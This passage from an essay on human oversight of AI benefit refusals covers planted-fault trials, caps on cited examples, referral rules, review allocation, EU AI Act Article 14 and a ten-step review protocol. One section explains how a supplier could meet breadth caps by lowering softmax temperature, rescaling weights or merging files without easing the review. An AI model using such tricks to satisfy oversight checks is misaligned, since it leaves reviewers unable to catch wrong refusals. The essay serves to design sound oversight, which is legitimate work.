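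In the earlier years, roughly 100 images per screener were enough for a reliability of 0.7, meaning 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between screeners. A score that can send someone for retraining should have a reliability of at least 0.8, which took 214 images on average. If faults were planted at the airport's rate, a benefits officer would have to open about 3,450 files to encounter 100 of them. An office that needs only an average across its officers can pool their results and get an answer much sooner.

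Screeners who found more of the planted images were more likely to catch testers who tried to smuggle real prohibited items through security. This is good evidence that planted faults measure a real skill. But the screeners found a larger share of the planted images than of the real items, so an office should treat the recognition rate from such a trial as probably too high. The average score also rose over the four years, and Buser and colleagues could not tell how much of the rise came from screeners getting to know the images. Officers might likewise learn what a planted fault looks like.

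The airport data had no usable record of false alarms, so an office should count its own. If officers wrongly find fault with 5% of sound files, the chance of at least one false alarm on a flawless list is 51% with 14 random draws and 71% with 24. Much of the benefit of extra draws would then disappear, because an alarm would be only weak evidence of a real fault.

### How long professionals take

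Published checking times are a poor substitute for a trial. In the CSIRO experiment, people shown three passages rejected about 81% of false answers and took an average of 33 seconds per answer. If every rejection came from finding the fault, τ would be about 20 seconds, as in the first calculation. But people also rejected some correct answers, so the true τ is likely to be longer.

Lawyers who sort documents before a trial work at a comparable speed. Pace and Zakaras (2012), in RAND's *Where the Money Goes*, report that the highest claims for unaided review were about 100 documents an hour, or 36 seconds each. That rate assumes simple documents and experienced, highly motivated reviewers, and is a claim about what is possible rather than a measured average. There appear to be no published measurements of how long professional fact-checkers spend on each source.

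The lawyers also judge whether a document is relevant to a case, not whether it contains a mistake, and they often disagree. In one study that Pace and Zakaras describe, seven teams of lawyers with similar training and the same instructions reviewed the same 28,000 documents, grouped into 12,000 families. One team marked 23% of the families relevant and another marked 54%. Knowing the time per document is therefore no substitute for measuring the recognition rate.

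Reading speed also limits how many examples an officer can check. Pace and Zakaras note that a trained speed reader can skim about 1,000 words a minute with roughly 50% comprehension. At that rate, an officer with ten minutes could skim three 3,000-word files and have one minute left to decide the claim.

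## Ways a protocol can limit breadth, and what each costs

An office that knows how many files its officers can check still has to keep each review within that number. It can cap the number or breadth of the examples an officer sees or the AI system uses. It can also refer broad decisions elsewhere, do some of the checking in advance, or send fewer decisions to reviewers. No known experiment has tested any of these methods on people who check cited examples, so the case for each rests on indirect evidence and calculation.

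### Showing only the heaviest examples

The simplest cap limits the display. The system decides as before, but the officer sees only the claims with the most weight and a note of how much weight the hidden claims carry. For the hospital claim, a cap of three would show the refusals with weights of 0.40, 0.20 and 0.10, and the note would read "7 more claims, 30% of the weight".

If a weighted vote makes the decision, the note is informative, because the seven hidden claims hold only 30% of the weight and cannot outvote the three visible refusals if those are sound. With twenty equally weighted examples, a cap of four would hide 80% of the weight, and the officer could conclude very little. The hidden percentage is also less useful when the weights are estimates of influence. If the system sets negative scores to zero, for example, the hidden 30% does not reflect claims that counted against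 refusal.

This method does not reduce the AI's accuracy, but the officer judges a selection that may hide the problem. Even a careful reading of the top three files cannot reveal an appeal ruling in the seventh. The page-selecting tool HANSEL missed about 14% of the relevant pages, yet its users became more confident. A better note would list every hidden claim's outcome and the reason for it, so the officer could see that two of the seven were grants.

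### Deciding from few examples

An office can avoid hiding votes by using a system that decides from only a few examples. COMiX, an image classifier by Sivaprasad, Kangin and colleagues (2025), works this way. It finds the training image most like the new one and takes that image's label as a first guess. It then selects the M features that best distinguish the guessed class and, for each feature, finds the K training images that match most closely. Each match counts as one vote for its own label, and the most common label wins. In one example, seven matches were Bombay cats and one was a boxer dog, so the system correctly answered "Bombay cat".

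The table compares its accuracy with a standard network, an interpretable network called B-cos, and a vote among the three nearest training images.

| Images | Standard network | B-cos | Three nearest images | COMiX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pets | 90.3% | 89.3% | 89.2% | 87.7% |
| Birds | 79.6% | 79.2% | 79.0% | 74.1% |
| Cars | 90.7% | 86.5% | 88.0% | 86.8% |
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 93.3% | 93.1% | 93.3% | 91.2% |
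| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 78.6% | 76.1% | 74.2% | 76.4% |
| ImageNet (1,000 classes) | 78.9% | 77.8% | 75.2% | 74.3% |

COMiX was 2 to 5 percentage points less accurate than the standard network. Voting among three images barely reduced accuracy on some datasets but reduced it by more than 4 points on another. When Sivaprasad and colleagues varied K and M, they found a trade-off between accuracy and concise explanations. The loss in accuracy also depends on the network. With four other networks, COMiX was at most half a point less accurate at classifying birds than the matching version of B-cos.

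A small loss of accuracy can cancel a large increase in the share of errors people catch. Suppose a system's accuracy falls from 90% to 87%, so that it makes 130 errors in 1,000 claims instead of 100. If officers used to catch 40% of the errors, they would now have to catch 54% to keep the number of uncaught errors at 60. Sivaprasad and colleagues did not test whether people catch more errors with COMiX.

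Even here, the decision depends on more than the matches. The network learned how to compare images from its entire training set, and the first guess determines which features count. Sivaprasad and colleagues prove that identical explanations always go with identical predictions, but only if every match agrees with the first guess, which the boxer dog did not.

Giving a language model fewer past cases may not make its decisions worse. In experiments by Yao and colleagues, two of the models agreed with human judges more often when given no past cases.

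### Referring broad decisions for fuller review

A protocol can also leave the explanation unchanged and send the decision elsewhere when its coverage number is too high. Suppose an officer has time to check four files. Covering 70% of the weight of the hospital claim takes three files, so the claim would stay with the officer. If the rule required 90%, the officer would need to check seven, so the claim would go to a colleague with more time, or the office would withhold the recommendation and decide the claim from scratch.

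Giving some claims extra time leaves less for the rest. An office with 100 officer-hours a week can review 600 claims at ten minutes each. If one claim in five needs 40 minutes, those 120 claims take 80 hours, and the other 480 get two and a half minutes each. Patent offices offer some evidence of how shorter reviews affect decisions. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) describes research finding that promoted examiners, who get fewer hours for each application, search less and grant more patents, and that those patents are less valid on average.

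Breadth may also be a poor guide to which decisions need more time. A routine refusal may have a long list because the office has refused hundreds of similar claims, while a decision with a single heavily weighted example may rest on a past decision that was wrong. No study seems to have tested whether AI decisions with broad lists are wrong more often. An office can find out by fully reviewing a random sample of decisions with broad lists and with narrow ones. Unless it does, some claimants may wait longer for no benefit.

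### Checking the pool in advance

Staff can check that a past claim is authentic and correctly decided before the system cites it. Officers then have to judge only how closely it resembles the new claim. This limits the work per example, not the number of examples.

The saving can be large for a small pool. Checking 2,000 past claims for ten minutes each takes 333 hours. If this saves one minute per file, and the office does 600 reviews a week with four files each, the office recovers the time in about eight weeks. The method does not work for the training data of a large language model, because reading five million passages for one minute each would take one person roughly fifty working years.

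Sivaprasad and colleagues note that COMiX can draw its examples from a trusted collection instead of its training data, for instance in medicine, where the training data may contain errors. In their tests, accuracy fell by a further 1 to 4 points on five sets of images when the network cited images it had not trained on. An office that replaces its old records with a checked pool might see a similar drop in accuracy, although the experiment did not test a cleaner pool.

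A mistake in the advance check can also do more damage than a mistake in a single review. If a checker approves a wrong refusal and the system later cites it 300 times, every officer who trusts the approval will miss the error. Outcomes can also go out of date when a rule changes or a claimant wins an appeal, so the office needs to date each check and repeat it when the law changes.

### Limiting which decisions reach reviewers

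The remaining approach limits the number of decisions rather than the examples in each one. Naito studies places such as patent offices and scientific journals, where people can use AI to submit far more material than before. Careful review is possible only if

V × L ≤ C

where V is the number of items, L is the review time each one needs, and C is the total time reviewers have. If V × L grows by a fixed percentage each year while the staff grows by a fixed number, it must eventually exceed C.

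A cap on cited examples is a one-off saving in time per item, which achieves little if the load keeps growing. By Naito's formulas, if the load grows by 30% a year and the staff does not grow, halving the time per item postpones the overload by only 2.6 years.

*Flow-by-Flow* instead limits the hours that reviewers work in each period and leaves unfinished items in a queue. Every item then gets enough time, but the wait can grow without limit. An office that reviews 600 claims a week and receives 700 will have a backlog of 1,200 after twelve weeks, or a two-week wait. To slow the inflow, Naito would give each submitter an allowance and impose a burden on anyone who exceeds it or submits something unusually complex. Naito's example is several hours of waiting in person at an office, though he does not recommend this in its present form. It would be even harder to justify for people claiming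 benefits, who have little reason to file hundreds of claims.

In simulations, this design delayed overload by a median of three years compared with hiring and training alone. The advantage disappeared in most runs if submitters learned to evade the complexity score within about six years. These results depend on assumed growth rates, because nobody has put the design into practice.

Where reviewers can't check everything, an office has to choose what they check. Ye, Lyu and Tao (2026), in *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics*, study how to divide a fixed number of human answers among many questions that an AI has also answered. The ideal number for each question is proportional to

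√(importance × difficulty / cost)

Here, a question's difficulty is the variation in human answers that the AI's predictions don't explain. In a survey with 68 questions, difficulty ranged from 0.024 to 0.239. If importance and cost were equal, the hardest question would need about three times as many human answers as the easiest. The method estimates difficulties as answers arrive, since they aren't known in advance.

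In simulations, the method needed up to 22.7% fewer human answers than an equal division to reach the same error in the estimated averages. In the real survey, it needed up to 4.5% fewer. A benefits office could use it to estimate the AI's error rate for each benefit, but it does not identify which individual refusals are wrong.

*Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value* (Shah, Mandal and Azhar, 2026) proposes choosing cases where the reviewer's opinion could change the outcome. If the office values correctly granting a claim five times as much as correctly refusing one, it should refuse only when the probability that the claimant is eligible is below one in six. A review that raises this probability from 2% to 10% leaves the refusal in place, while one that raises it from 10% to 40% turns a refusal into a grant. *Boundary regret* is the value of the best action after the review minus the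 value of the action the AI would have taken. In the second case, granting is worth 0.4 × 5 = 2 and refusing is worth 0.6, so the boundary regret is 1.4.

Shah and colleagues tested the idea with existing judgements by five radiologists on 500 chest X-rays. They chose cases by their boundary regret, estimated before the review, and compared this method with six others. The table gives the average gain in correct decisions for this method and two of the others when all errors are equally bad.

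| Share of X-rays reviewed | Highest boundary regret | Closest to the AI's threshold | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.6 points | 4.0 points | 1.8 points |
| 10% | 8.8 points | 7.4 points | 3.9 points |
| 20% | 16.4 points | 14.4 points | 7.6 points |
| 50% | 33.3 points | 28.0 points | 20.2 points |

The much simpler method of choosing the cases closest to the threshold achieved most of the gain. When detecting a disease was worth five times as much as correctly ruling it out, the two methods performed almost equally well. The gains were unusually large because the AI was so often wrong. Reviewing half of the cases could not have added 33 points unless the AI alone was wrong on at least a third of all cases.

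The method depends on the AI's own probabilities, so it can miss errors the AI is confident about. When Shah and colleagues distorted those probabilities in one simulation, about half of the cases where a review had no value appeared worth reviewing. They also warn that a badly chosen set of values can leave some groups of people with too little review, and recommend checking which groups lose review.

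### Meeting a cap without easing the review

A supplier can meet almost any single limit without reducing the officer's work. If the office caps the inverse Simpson number at 4, list B passes at 3.9, even though it takes 41 files to cover 90% of its weight. The hospital claim fails at 4.4, even though only seven files are needed to cover the same share.

Lowering the softmax temperature also reduces measured breadth. For the three cases with scores of 3, 2 and 1, lowering it from 2 to 0.5 reduces the inverse Simpson number from 2.6 to 1.3, but the officer still has the same three files to read.

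A limit on the coverage number has a similar weakness. If the supplier deletes the six lightest claims from the hospital list and rescales the other four weights to add up to 1, the coverage number for 90% falls from seven to four. A limit on the plain count gives the supplier a reason to combine several past claims into one long document.

Patent applicants have responded similarly to fees. Naito reports that after the European Patent Office began charging for extra claims in 2008, applicants filed fewer claims but kept the same breadth of protection. Patent descriptions have grown longer for two decades where applicants pay for claims but pay almost nothing for length.

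Naito suggests a score that combines several features, each divided by its usual value:

S = Π max(1, x_i)^(w_i)

Here x_i is a feature and w_i is the importance given to it. For cited examples, the features could be the number of files, pages and different rules involved. Suppose an explanation has ten times the usual number of pages but only a fifth of the usual number of files and rules. With equal importance, simple multiplication gives 10 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.4, which looks easy. But the formula counts anything below 1 as 1, so the score is 10.

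Nobody has tested such a score against actual review times, and Naito expects people to learn to evade it eventually. An office can protect itself better if it calculates breadth from the system's original scores, uses settings the supplier cannot change alone, and measures how many planted faults its officers find.

### The case against a cap

Some questions need more evidence than a cap allows. A single file may be enough to settle whether an earlier claimant was over the savings limit, but it can't show that the office has always applied the limit the same way. In the CSIRO experiment, people given the whole article did somewhat better on lists and summaries than people given three passages, though the difference could have been due to chance. A cap also leaves officers fewer files to compare for shared mistakes or contradictions.

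A cap might change little for officers who seldom open files, but might deprive conscientious officers of evidence they would have read. A claimant who appeals may also need a file that the display left out.

However, in the workshops run by Faas and colleagues, people who tried to check every answer found it ineffective and frustrating, and they preferred to concentrate on borderline cases. Their preference does not show that focusing on those cases would catch more errors, but an instruction that officers cannot follow is unlikely to help.

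Most of the objections apply to caps on what officers may see. An office can instead limit the number of files they must open and keep the others available. Officers may rarely look beyond the required files, though, so the office still has to choose them well.

### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it, interpret its output correctly, override it and stop it. Oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context of use.

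Article 14 sets only one number. When a system identifies someone remotely from biometric data such as their face, at least two competent people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum. The article does not specify how many examples or sources a reviewer must check or how long they must spend, and no official guidance appears to do so either.

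A system that recommends refusing benefits would probably count as high-risk. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists certain uses of AI in access to essential public services as high-risk, and it mentions public benefits when explaining why the law is needed.

The rules for these uses apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, timeline last updated October 2026). The EU postponed the rules partly because the technical standards were late. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, describes the compliance burden caused by this and other delays. By October, only a standard on quality management was available, so a later standard could still set a number for reviews.

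The law does not settle how an office should prove that its oversight works. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) considers tests that range from simple checklists to expensive experiments in high-risk uses. A checklist could confirm that a screen never shows more than four files, but the office would need an experiment to learn whether officers catch errors using those files.

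### A protocol for the benefits office

Nobody has tested the protocol below as a whole. It assumes ten minutes per claim, and an office should replace the protocol's numbers with its own measurements.

1. Before using the system, staff check the past claims it can cite, starting with those it cites most often. They confirm that each file is genuine and correctly decided, merge duplicates and record the date.
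2. Officers look for planted faults in copies of old files under two different time limits. The office uses the results to decide how many files fit into a review.
3. The office fixes the temperature, the number of neighbours and the treatment of negative scores in its contract with the supplier. After any change, it repeats the trial.
4. For each new claim, the officer reads the claim and the rule before looking at any past claims, because similar examples can distort people's judgement of a new case.
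5. The screen then shows the three heaviest refusals and the most similar granted claim, with the decisive paragraph marked in each. A table gives the outcome, reason and weight of every cited claim, and the officer can open any of them.
6. The office's own software also draws one of the remaining claims at random, with a probability proportional to its weight.
7. The officer notes whether each file supports the recommendation, then accepts it, rejects it or refers the claim.
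8. A second officer spends 40 minutes on any claim that the first one refers, and on any claim whose three heaviest examples hold less than 60% of the weight.
9. The software logs which files the officer opened, the active time on each and the officer's notes. In one review in twenty, it replaces a past claim with a copy that contains a planted fault. It reveals the fault after the officer answers and shows the genuine file before the decision takes effect.
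10. Each week, experienced staff fully re-examine ten decided claims chosen at random. They read every cited file and search the records for similar granted claims that the system did not cite.

The first of the two calculations in the previous section can estimate how much the extra files reduce the chance of finding a fault. Suppose that reading the new claim and writing the decision take three minutes, and that an officer who spends 60 seconds on a faulty file has a 63% chance of finding the fault. If one of the ten refusals contains a fault, spending the remaining seven minutes on the four heaviest gives a 64% chance of finding it. Replacing the fourth with a random draw lowers the chance to 62%, and adding the granted claim as a fifth file lowers it to 57%. In return, the officer sees how a similar claim succeeded, which none of the refusals can show. If checking the pool in advance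 halved the time needed to find a fault, the chance would rise from 57% to 71%.

The protocol also reduces the number of claims the office can handle. With 100 officer-hours a week, ten full re-examinations might take 10 hours and thirty referrals 20 hours. The other 70 hours are enough for 420 ordinary reviews, compared with 600 if officers did only ordinary reviews. About 21 of the 420 would contain a planted fault, so the office would have results from roughly 200 faults after ten weeks.

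Managers should judge reviews by the faults officers find, not the files they open, because an officer under pressure can open a file without reading it. Managers can still use the log to help explain a poor result. If officers miss faults in files they never opened, the office can shorten the required list or allow more time. If they miss faults in files they spent a minute reading, a lower cap alone is unlikely to help, and the office should look at its training, its marked paragraphs or the records.
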